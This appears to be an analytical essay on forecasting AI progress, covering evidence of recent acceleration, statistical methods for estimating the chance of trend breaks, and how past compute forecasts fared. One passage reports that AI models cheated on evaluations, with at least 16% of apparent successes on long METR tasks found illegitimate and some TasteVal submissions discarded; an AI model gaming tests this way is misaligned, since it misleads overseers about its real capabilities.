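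Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant break when they ignored compute and compared only final scores with the expert's. These scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two results are compatible because a run's score usually climbs quickly at first and then flattens, as in this invented example of an expert's 40-hour run.

| Model's final score after 40 hours (expert's final score = 1) | Time the expert needed to reach it | Compute multiplier |
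|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

Between the first two rows, the score rises by 80% and the multiplier rises tenfold. Between the last two, the score rises by only 11%, but the multiplier quadruples. Steady gains in score can therefore look like a sudden acceleration in compute saved as models approach the expert's level. TasteVal's actual calculation is more complicated, because it compares each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the human baseline) is closest to it in release date, then converts the results to the human scale. The flattening could still account for part of the break. If it does, the savings in compute would still be real, but they would be weaker evidence that the models themselves suddenly began to improve faster.

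The test also covers a narrow range of skills. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The tasks provide the research problem, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good one.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate its own development, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The result assumes that a trend of about nine months will continue for several years and that skill at choosing problems will improve as quickly as skill at designing experiments.

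### What could make steady progress look faster

Nearly all of these measures use tasks whose answers a program can check. Epoch's three accelerating metrics mostly measure coding and math, the fields where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Progress on work that is harder to judge may not have sped up.

TasteVal includes a small test of this. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data, so a model had to build its own way of measuring success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, so clear scoring raised the multipliers without obviously changing the rate of improvement. With only four tasks and two models, the test is far from conclusive, and a human still designed the hidden score.

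Another difficulty is that a point on the ECI has no natural size. If Epoch stretched the scale above 135 so that each point became two, steady progress would appear to double in speed once models passed that level. But stretching the scale wouldn't change the order of the models. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, reached only 137.6 two months later. Reasoning models were ahead on any version of the scale, so the jump in 2024 was real. The order of the models can't confirm Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 in the same way, because the newest models are in a range that no earlier model had reached, where the size of a point depends on a few of the hardest benchmarks.

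The three measures also aren't independent, so acceleration in all three is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. They cover many of the same models, Epoch used similar formulas for the ECI and the math index, and developers train their models for this kind of task.

Cheating by models could distort several measures of progress at once. According to Metavert, at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's test were found on review to be illegitimate. If a model appears to succeed half the time and 16% of those successes don't count, its true success rate is 42%. This affects the newest models most, because they have some success on the longest tasks, so it can exaggerate an acceleration. TasteVal did better. Its auditing program flagged none of the final submissions from four of the latest frontier models, and the researchers discarded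 other submissions after confirming cheating.

METR is finding progress harder to track, even for public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly but becoming harder to measure.

Even a real acceleration may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. For example, if reinforcement learning goes from 1% to half of training compute within two years, while total compute grows 5x a year, the compute used for it grows about 35x a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth has to fall back towards 5x. Gains that came from this rapid expansion would then slow too.

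A low starting point could explain the 2024 acceleration well. The public ECI frontier showed no slowdown by June 2026, but the period in which one was predicted had only just begun. A low starting point explains the later acceleration less well, because METR saw a breakdown of Anthropic's training compute by domain and still ruled out faster compute growth as the cause. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't involve reinforcement learning, also began to fall faster in February 2026. If AI assistance is the main cause, the gains could continue for as long as better models keep speeding up research.

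## How does a count of past breaks become a forecast?

To turn a count of past breaks into a probability, a forecaster has to assume something about when breaks happen. The simplest assumption is that a trend is equally likely to break in every year, regardless of what happened before. The forecaster then only has to estimate the yearly rate, using the count as evidence.

### A constant rate that nobody knows

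If breaks arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) a year (a Poisson process), the chance of none in the next t years is e^(−λt). At one break every 20 years, λ is 0.05, and the chance of a decade without a break is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

For a forecaster who has seen k breaks in T years, the natural estimate of the rate λ is k ÷ T. But a somewhat lower or higher rate could easily have produced the same count, so it is better to average over all the possible rates, which takes three steps.

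1. Before looking at the data, give each rate a weight of 1/λ. This prior is scale-free, which means that rates between 0.01 and 0.1 get the same total weight as rates between 0.1 and 1, and that nothing changes if the forecaster measures time in months.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability of the observed record at that rate, which is proportional to λᵏ × e^(−λT). Most of the weight now lies on rates fairly close to k ÷ T.
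3. Average e^(−λt), the chance of no break in the next t years, using the new weights.

The average has a simple form:

P(no break in t years) = ∫ λ^(k−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(k−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (T ÷ (T + t))^k

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derive this formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* and apply it to earthquakes. If a 70-year record of technology trends contains three breaks, the chance of none in the next ten years is (70/80)³, or 0.67, so the chance of at least one is 33%. If the three breaks came in a 16-year record, the chance of none is (16/26)³, or 0.23, and the chance of at least one is 77%.

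Treating k ÷ T as the exact rate would give 35% and 85%. The averaged figures are lower because the true rate may be well below that estimate, which would make a decade without a break quite likely. This uncertainty about the rate matters more when the forecast period is long compared with the record.

### Laplace's rule depends on the unit of time

Many forecasters instead use Laplace's rule of succession, from the early 19th century. If an event has happened in S of n trials, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next trial at (S + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any trials, that every probability between zero and one is equally likely.

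The rule works well for coin tosses, where everyone agrees on what a trial is. A technology trend has no natural trials, so the forecaster has to choose how long each one lasts. The table shows the rule applied to a trend that has held for ten years without a break.

| Length of one trial | Trials so far | Chance of a break in the next ten years | Chance of a break in any decade, before seeing data |
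|---|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Year | 10 | 48% | 91% |
| Month | 120 | 49.8% | 99.2% |

The two forecasters have seen the same ten years but disagree because they started with very different assumptions, as the last column shows. The one who counts in decades starts by assuming a 50% chance of a break per decade. The one who counts in months assumes a 50% chance in the first month alone, which makes a decade without a break seem almost impossible.

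With more data, the choice of trial length matters less. With three breaks in 70 years, Laplace's rule gives a 44% chance of a break in the next decade if the trials are decades, 42% if they are years and 41% if they are months. As the trials become shorter, the chance of no break approaches (T ÷ (T + t))^(k+1), which is the earlier formula with one extra, "virtual" break. The virtual break raises the chance of a break in the two worked examples from 33% to 41% and from 77% to 86%.

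Sevilla and Erdil recommend the exponent k + 1 if the forecaster chose the observation period without regard to the breaks, and k if the period starts at the first recorded break. A period that starts at a break is certain to contain one, so that break provides no evidence about the rate. The forecaster should drop it from the count, leaving k − 1, and adding the virtual break then brings the exponent to k.

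The example of large earthquakes in Chile shows how much the prior matters when events are few. Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Based on those three earthquakes, the scale-free prior, with the first earthquake dropped and no virtual one added, gave a 62% chance in 2022 of another by the start of 2030. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. Based on the 14 such earthquakes since 1906, the scale-free prior gave 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave about 60%.

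### A trend that has never broken

If k is zero, the scale-free formula gives a 100% chance that the trend never breaks, which is absurd. The prior puts unlimited weight on rates near zero, and a record without breaks can't remove it. For this case Sevilla and Erdil use an exponent of one:

P(no break in t years) = T ÷ (T + t)

This formula follows from Laplace's rule when the trials are made ever shorter, and also from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favors hypotheses a short computer program can express. It gives a trend that has held for T years an even chance of holding for another T.

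The formula can be far too pessimistic about young trends. Epoch AI's trend line for the price-performance of AI chips starts in 2023. If that trend has held for three years, the chance of a break in the next ten is 10 ÷ 13, or 77%, the same as for a trend that broke three times in 16 years. Almost all of that figure comes from the virtual break. The forum discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a similar criticism of Laplace's rule, that it tends to overstate the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the first trial. Sevilla and Erdil also warn against using their rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period.

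When the record is short, it is better to borrow a rate from comparable cases, as the researcher Tom Davidson has done in forecasting AI timelines. The forecaster acts as though they had already watched a similar trend for V years and seen one break, which changes the formula to (V + T) ÷ (V + T + t). By the strict count, the three longest records in computing contain four breaks in about 310 years of data, or one every 78 years. With V at 78 and three years since without a break, the chance of a break in the next decade is 11% rather than 77%. This estimate holds only if the AI chip trend is comparable to those older trends.

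### Choosing the window

Both worked examples could describe the training compute of AI models. The records begin in 1952, and the loose count includes three candidate breaks, in 2010, late 2015 and 2018. That makes three breaks in the 70 years to 2022, or three in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026. The table runs both windows to 2026 and varies what counts as a break, with k as the exponent throughout.

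| Breaks counted | Chance of a break in ten years, counting from 1952 | Counting from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 only | 12% | 38% |
| 2010, with 2015 and 2018 as a single event | 22% | 62% |
| 2010, 2015 and 2018 separately | 32% | 77% |

Moving the start of the window raises the forecast by 27 to 45 points. Adding the virtual break to the 1952 column would raise it by only 8 to 10 points. So the choice of window and of what counts as a break can matter much more than the choice of formula.

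Each window is defensible. Starting in 1952 uses all the data and avoids choosing a start date because something happened then. But training compute once grew mainly through better chips, and its growth now depends heavily on budgets, which can change faster. The early data are also so sparse that a five-year change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

All three breaks came in the last 16 of the 74 years. If they had fallen at random over the whole period, the chance of that would be (16/74)³, or about 1%. This suggests that breaks have become either more frequent or easier to see.

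The figures in the top and bottom rows also describe different events. The 12% is the chance of a break that would be included in the strict count, like the one in 2010. The 77% is the chance of any break, including smaller and more doubtful changes. A forecaster who takes the probability from the bottom row and the size of the break from the top row will greatly exaggerate the risk.

### Clusters and shared causes

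A constant rate also implies that one break does not make another more likely. Economists have long debated whether this holds for "basic innovations", the major inventions that open up new industries. In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested for several kinds of clustering with Poisson regression, which models the number of innovations each year. They found support only for the weakest kind, overdispersion. The variance of the yearly counts was larger than their average, while a constant rate should make the two equal. The rate therefore seems to vary, but not necessarily predictably.

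De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted repeating waves to yearly innovation counts from 1764 to 1976. Their results suggest cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But the data cover only three and a half rounds of the longest cycle, and five overlapping waves can fit a lot of random variation. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), a review of this literature, warns that people see cycles in economic data much as gamblers see patterns at a roulette wheel. Forecasters should allow for a rate of breaks that varies over time but not try to time the next break from past cycles.

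Silverberg also distinguishes a swarm of related innovations set off by one major innovation from unrelated innovations that happen to come close together. For a base rate, a swarm is better treated as one event. If the three candidate breaks in training compute all belonged to the same shift towards large AI budgets, then k is one, and the chance of a new cluster in the next decade is 12.5% on the 70-year record, rather than 33%. But if the cluster is still under way, another break within it could come soon.

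A similar problem arises when several trends share a cause. Suppose a forecaster follows five trends, each with a 33% chance of breaking within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one breaks is 87%. If all five depend on the same source of money, that chance could be as low as 33%, but then they would all break together. The end of Dennard scaling, for example, slowed growth in both clock speeds and computation per dollar. A forecaster whose prediction depends on several trends continuing at once should model the common cause first and then its effect on each trend.

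### Do old trends last longer?

The hazard rate may also change as a trend ages. Under the Lindy effect, the longer something has lasted, the longer it is expected to keep lasting. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this can happen even if things don't grow sturdier with age, though people often explain it that way.

His argument starts with a constant hazard rate that could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, M. Averaged over those rates, the chance of surviving to age t is:

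S(t) = (1 − e^(−Mt)) ÷ (Mt)

For large t, this is close to 1 ÷ (Mt), so a trend of any age has about a one-half chance of lasting as long again. The observer has learned from the trend's survival that the rate is probably low, but the trend itself has not changed.

The break formula already lowers the estimated rate as years pass without a break. With three breaks in 16 years, the estimated rate is 3/16, or 19% a year. If the next ten years have no breaks, it falls to 3/26, or 12%. A forecaster who then lowers the probability further because the trend is old counts the same evidence twice.

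The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion by assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a thing's life. There is then a 95% chance that it will last another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Of the 44 Broadway plays running when Gott's paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the interval. But for a 16-year-old trend, the interval runs from five months to 624 years, which is too wide to be useful. Ord also shows that the simpler estimate, that a thing will last as long again, is too high as often as it is too low but may still be poor. For example, a one-year-old child would be expected to live one more year and an 80-year-old another 80.

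The Lindy effect can hold even when the hazard, or risk of ending, rises with age. Ord finds that older things still have longer expected futures if the hazard rises as a power of time and its scale is unknown. For a hazard proportional to age, the chance of lasting as long again falls from a half to a quarter. If the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age, the effect disappears. It also fades if the rate cannot be close to zero, because long survival then stops being evidence of an even lower rate.

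A trend approaching a limit can become more likely to break each year. Suppose the cost of a developer's largest cluster triples every year, and its backers will stop at some point within the next five triplings. If each of the five is equally likely to be the last, the chance of a break is 20% in the first year. If the trend survives that year, the chance is 25% in the second, then 33%, 50% and finally 100%. A forecaster who assumed that a trend becomes safer with age would lower the estimated risk each year while the actual risk rose. The same applies to physical limits when engineers know roughly where they are. A count of past breaks doesn't include this information, so the forecaster has to add it.

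### Letting growth vary every year

Another approach counts no breaks at all. It treats every year's growth as partly random and asks how far those random changes could carry the series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ (mu) is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock. In a random walk, the shock is permanent and the next year starts from the new level, whereas in an ordinary regression the forecast returns to the fitted line after a bad year.

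To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest value and add the average yearly change of the last m years, τ times over. The variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The term τ represents new shocks, which accumulate each year. The term τ²/m represents the error in the estimated drift, which grows with each year of the forecast and shrinks with a longer record. The two terms are equal when the forecast is as long as the record.

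Suppose K is 0.2 orders of magnitude, the record covers 15 yearly changes and the forecast is for ten years. The variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/15), or 0.67, so the standard error is about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of 6.6. Because K is estimated from only 15 changes, the errors follow a Student t distribution, which has slightly wider tails than the normal. The 90% interval extends about 1.4 orders of magnitude on each side of the central forecast. If training compute had been growing 5x a year, the central forecast would be growth of 7 orders of magnitude in ten years, with a range of about 5.6 to 8.4.

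Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, out of 66 for which they had data. Most were chemicals, but the sample also included transistors, computer memory, solar panels, cars and DNA sequencing. Starting from past dates, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

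The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to cluster together, as do bad years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting 63% of each shock carry over into the next year, and the predicted errors then matched the actual ones well. In the worked example, this raises the standard error from 0.8 to 1.1 orders of magnitude.

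Their data contain several clear breaks. They didn't model these separately, but the measured errors include any damage the breaks did to the forecasts. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Errors also kept shrinking as m rose from 4 to 16, which is indirect evidence that the pace didn't change often. If it had, older data would have made the forecasts worse, and a short record would have worked best. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test a larger m, so the test provides little evidence about changes that come every few decades.

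Applying the method to training compute requires some caution because Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and they suspected that quantities produced depart from exponential growth more systematically than costs do. They also found that faster trends are noisier. K was 0.10 orders of magnitude for transistors, 0.17 for computer memory and 0.36 for DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest, by more than half each year on average. Training compute has grown faster than any of these improved, so a K of 0.2 may be too low.

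Switching to a different trend does little to prevent large forecast errors. Wright's law links a technology's cost to the total number of units ever made, rather than to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with those from the time trend and found that the two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

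### How the two forecasts differ

Yearly noise spreads a forecast evenly on both sides of the trend, while a rare slowdown leaves most outcomes on the old trend and puts the rest well below it. The table compares these two effects on ten years of training compute, in orders of magnitude. Growth starts at 5x a year. In the version with breaks, growth has a 33% chance of dropping to 1.5x a year, with the drop equally likely at any time in the decade. The noise has the standard error of 0.8 from the worked example.

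| Source of uncertainty | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly noise | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| One possible slowdown | 3.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |

The possible slowdown affects the low end of the forecast far more than the noise does. In the combined forecast, the lowest tenth of outcomes are at least 3.7 orders of magnitude below the old trend, while the highest tenth are more than 0.9 above it. The forecast has a single peak with a long tail on the left because the break could come at any time. If the forecaster knew that a budget limit would either bind in year 2 or not at all, there would be two peaks, one near 7 and one near 2.8, and the average would fall between them, where there are almost no outcomes.

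The random walk also adapts slowly after a break. Suppose a series grew by exactly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for ten years, then by exactly 0.4 a year for five. A forecaster who fits a random walk to all 15 years finds a drift of 0.6 and a K of 0.15, and forecasts growth of 6 orders of magnitude over the next decade, with a standard error of 0.6. If the new pace holds, the series will grow by only 4 orders of magnitude, more than three standard errors below the forecast.

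### A simulation that combines them

Prophet, a free forecasting program from Facebook described in *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017), uses past breaks in a trend to simulate future ones. It finds past changes of pace in a series and assumes that future ones will be as frequent and, on average, as large. It draws their sizes from a Laplace distribution, so most are small, a few are large, and speed-ups and slowdowns are equally likely. Taylor and Letham call the assumption about frequency and size fairly strong and don't expect the resulting forecast intervals to be exact.

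Prophet uses a fixed rate of change, so it leaves out uncertainty about the rate itself. A forecaster can include that uncertainty, along with yearly noise, as follows.

1. Choose the window and the definition of a break, and count k breaks in T years. Estimate K from the yearly changes within each stretch between breaks, so that the breaks don't also count as noise.
2. For each simulated future, draw one break rate from a gamma distribution with shape k and mean k ÷ T. This is the same set of weights as in the break formula.
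3. Draw the starting growth rate from a normal distribution around the current estimate, with a standard deviation of K ÷ √m, where m is the number of yearly changes since the last break.
4. Go through the future year by year. In each year, a break occurs with probability 1 − e^(−λ). If it does, change the growth rate by an amount drawn from past breaks. Raise the probability in years when a known limit is close.
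5. Add a random shock each year with standard deviation K, and carry part of it into the next year if good and bad years tend to cluster.
6. Repeat 10,000 times and report the percentiles.

The simulation should draw the rate once per future, not every year, because yearly draws would average out the uncertainty and leave too few futures without a break. When no limit is foreseen, the share of futures without a break should match the formula's result, which is 67% for three breaks in 70 years and 23% for three in 16 years. Comparing the two is a quick way to check the code.

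In the fourth step, the choice of past breaks affects the forecast's direction as well as its width. When a simulation draws from the strict count, most of the simulated breaks are speedups. The extra breaks in the loose count are mostly slowdowns. A forecaster should therefore run the simulation with both counts, and with both a long and a short window, before reporting a single number.

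## How have published forecasts allowed for breaks, and how did they fare?

Most of the main published forecasts of AI compute extend the current trend until it reaches a limit, usually on money, and some rely on the forecaster's judgement for the date or shape of the slowdown. None uses a count of past breaks to estimate the probability of another. The oldest forecast dates from 2018, so there is now some evidence of how well they worked.

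### Carey's limit on money

Two months after OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the growth it described. Carey took the compute of the largest experiments to double every 3.5 months, or grow about tenfold a year. A dollar bought ten times more computation only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The rest is a short formula:

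time left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ present cost)

Carey put the present cost, that of AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. A limit of $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development each year, left 3.5 to 4.5 years. A limit of $200 billion left five or six. That was 1% of US GDP at the time, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. If specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four years. Carey therefore gave it 3.5 to 10 more years and stressed that these were upper bounds. (A footnote confuses years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year, but correcting this shortens the periods by less than a tenth.)

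The upper bounds held, but the trend ended long before anyone reached the spending limits. If it had continued to July 2025, the largest run would have used about 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates from vague public statements by xAI that it cost $490 million, a fortieth of Carey's lower spending limit. Carey also calculated that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the median of several estimates. On OpenAI's trend, a training run would have passed that amount by early 2022, three and a half years before Grok 4 came close to it.

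Lyzhov's 2021 post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it, though it had probably never been a single trend. A spending limit gives the latest date a trend can end, but it doesn't help if the forecaster has mismeasured the trend. Still, Carey's warning was better than the forecast of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who had told a congressional hearing that he expected the growth to continue for five years on proven hardware technology. By January 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered it clear that such growth could not last.

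### Epoch AI's return to Moore's law

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with a slower and better-measured growth rate, and used it to project the compute of the largest model up to 2080. In the projection, compute keeps doubling about every six months, as it had since 2010, and eventually returns to doubling about every 20 months, as it did before 2010. Epoch calls the date of this return the reversion date and gives three scenarios for it.

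| Scenario | Time for computation to become ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Almost none | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

Excluding the extra years, spending rises roughly 15,000-fold in each scenario before fast growth ends. The dates therefore depend on a spending limit, as in Carey's work, and differ because cheaper hardware makes the same budget last longer. The weights are Epoch's best guesses and give an average reversion date in 2031.

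Growth fades from one regime to the other. If R is the reversion date and g is the growth rate on a log scale, then

g = (fast rate)ʷ × (slow rate)¹⁻ʷ, where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²))

The weight w starts at one and falls towards zero. Epoch describes it as one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, and w reaches one half only after 1.18 times the stated period. With a reversion date of 2030, compute grows 4x a year in 2022, 3.6x in 2025 and 2.4x in 2030, compared with 2.1x in 2030 if the weight were one half. The reversion date therefore falls partway through a long slowdown, when growth is still well above the old rate of 1.5x.

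Epoch simulated 10,000 paths. For each, it drew a reversion date from the weighted scenarios and bootstrapped two growth rates, a slow one from models released before 2010 and a fast one from models released after. Because the early data are sparse, Epoch averaged the slow rate with the usual 20-month doubling time. The central projection was 10^25.9 FLOP for 2025 (interval 10^25.3 to 10^26.1) and 10^28.7 FLOP for 2030 (interval 10^26.7 to 10^29.5). Epoch called these projections, not predictions, and suspected that Moore's law might fail within a few decades.

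### Why the 2025 figure was too low

The best estimate for the largest model of 2025 is still Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10^26.7. That is six times the central projection and more than three times the top of the interval. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate doesn't depend on Grok 4 alone.

Part of the miss depends on which date in 2025 the forecast refers to. On 1 January, the largest known model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10^25.7), which is inside the interval and slightly below its centre. Grok-3 came out seven weeks later and used nine times as much compute. By July, the central projection had risen to about 10^26.2 FLOP, so Grok 4 used about three times the projected compute rather than six times.

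Faster growth explains most of the rest. Between Google's PaLM in April 2022 and Grok 4, the record rose 200-fold, or about 5x a year. At Epoch's rates, it would have risen about 80-fold. The assumed slowdown explains little of the difference, since without it the projected rise would still have been only 90-fold. The main error was to project the largest model's compute using a growth rate that Epoch had measured on milestone models of all sizes.

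The interval's upper end was also too low, only 0.24 orders of magnitude above the centre. The bootstrap covered uncertainty about the average growth rate, but not the scatter of individual record-setting runs around the trend. A single company can raise the record ninefold in a day, as xAI did. Growth in the simulation could only slow down, so sampling the reversion dates widened the interval mainly at the bottom.

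The projection looks more accurate in late 2026. Interpolating between Epoch's figures for 2025 and 2030 gives about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for December 2026. Epoch AI's summary, which has some out-of-date entries, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about half that. The 5x trend would put the record at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now, ten times Grok 4's compute.

Either growth has slowed or developers are keeping larger runs secret. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Claude Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the power and chips that AI companies had in late 2025. McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a reason for caution about that guess, though Mythos could be an exception. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will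 train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. On the 5x trend, someone would have done so by the end of 2025.

Developers may also have preferred smaller runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting large amounts of compute into experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Neither Carey's nor Epoch's forecast included this kind of break, in which developers could do a larger run but get better results by using the compute elsewhere.

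### Cotra's assumptions and the superforecasters' answers

Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute required from six biological comparisons, such as the computation done by a human brain. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, assuming that each would eventually level off.

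Spending levels off in her forecast because money is limited. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1% of the largest national economy's GDP, and from there spending would grow with that economy at about 3% a year. Her forecasts for the other two inputs, hardware prices and algorithms, rely more on judgement. She called the hardware price forecast her least robust, especially after 2040, and said she had spent very little time on algorithms.

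Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with records of accurate forecasting. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's assumptions. The last column adds what has happened since.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
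| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $490 million in 2025 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years (2025–2100) | 8.4 years (2024–2050) | About 7 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (her 2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | About 10¹⁸ for Grok 4 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years (2025–2100) | 4.1 years (2024–2050) | 1.7 years since 2023 |
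| Halving time of compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years (2025–2100) | 1.6 years (2024–2030) | About 8 months (2012–2023) |

Cotra did much better on spending, with a figure about twice the cost of Grok 4. In 2022 she lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025, and the largest known run did cost less. The superforecasters' answers imply that the most expensive run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, which Grok 4 passed 25 years early. Many of them had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. In effect, they forecast that rapid spending growth would end immediately, without naming a limit that would stop it.

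Whether Cotra or the superforecasters came closer on FLOP per dollar depends on how one measures it. Hadshar judged in 2023 that both forecasts were already wrong and that Cotra's would prove closer. Dividing Grok 4's compute by its cost gives a value nearer the superforecasters' figure. But that cost includes electricity and other expenses of running a data center, while the tournament's question was about the retail price of a chip.

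Cotra's largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the premises of her forecast impressively correct but its conclusion 20 years too late. The same retrospective, as quoted in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says she assumed efficiency gains of about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243. Her estimate came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet, and measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The superforecasters' estimate of 1.6 years was closer but still too slow, and their question covered only image recognition.

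With Cotra's own inputs, her model gives a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance is about 20%, and the implied median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending accounts for more of this difference than any other input. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model at all. Domain experts gave answers about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

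It is too early to say whether growth in spending on the largest training run has slowed since 2025, as Cotra expected. Growth in company budgets has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But nobody has published evidence of a training run that cost more than Grok 4's. If companies are spending the extra money on experiments and serving users, spending on the largest run could be close to Cotra's slower path even as total budgets triple or quadruple each year.

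Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model also used caps. It limited spending on one training run to a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. It also capped the total gain from better algorithms at a level based on an internal poll, and the gain from specialised hardware at 250-fold. These caps are so high that the assumed growth rates matter more in the early years. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median date for transformative AI as 2036. After Epoch AI raised the growth rates for investment and algorithms, among other changes, the median moved to 2029.

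### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

A slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this effect. METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to

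growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is experimental compute, the compute that researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ describes how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If E grows steadily, A settles into growth at λ/β times the rate of E. Assuming that experimental and training compute grow together, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

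All growth rates are on a log scale, and γ is the effect of training compute on the time horizon with algorithms held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of 0.95 from other work, so the constant is about 0.89. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth also halves.

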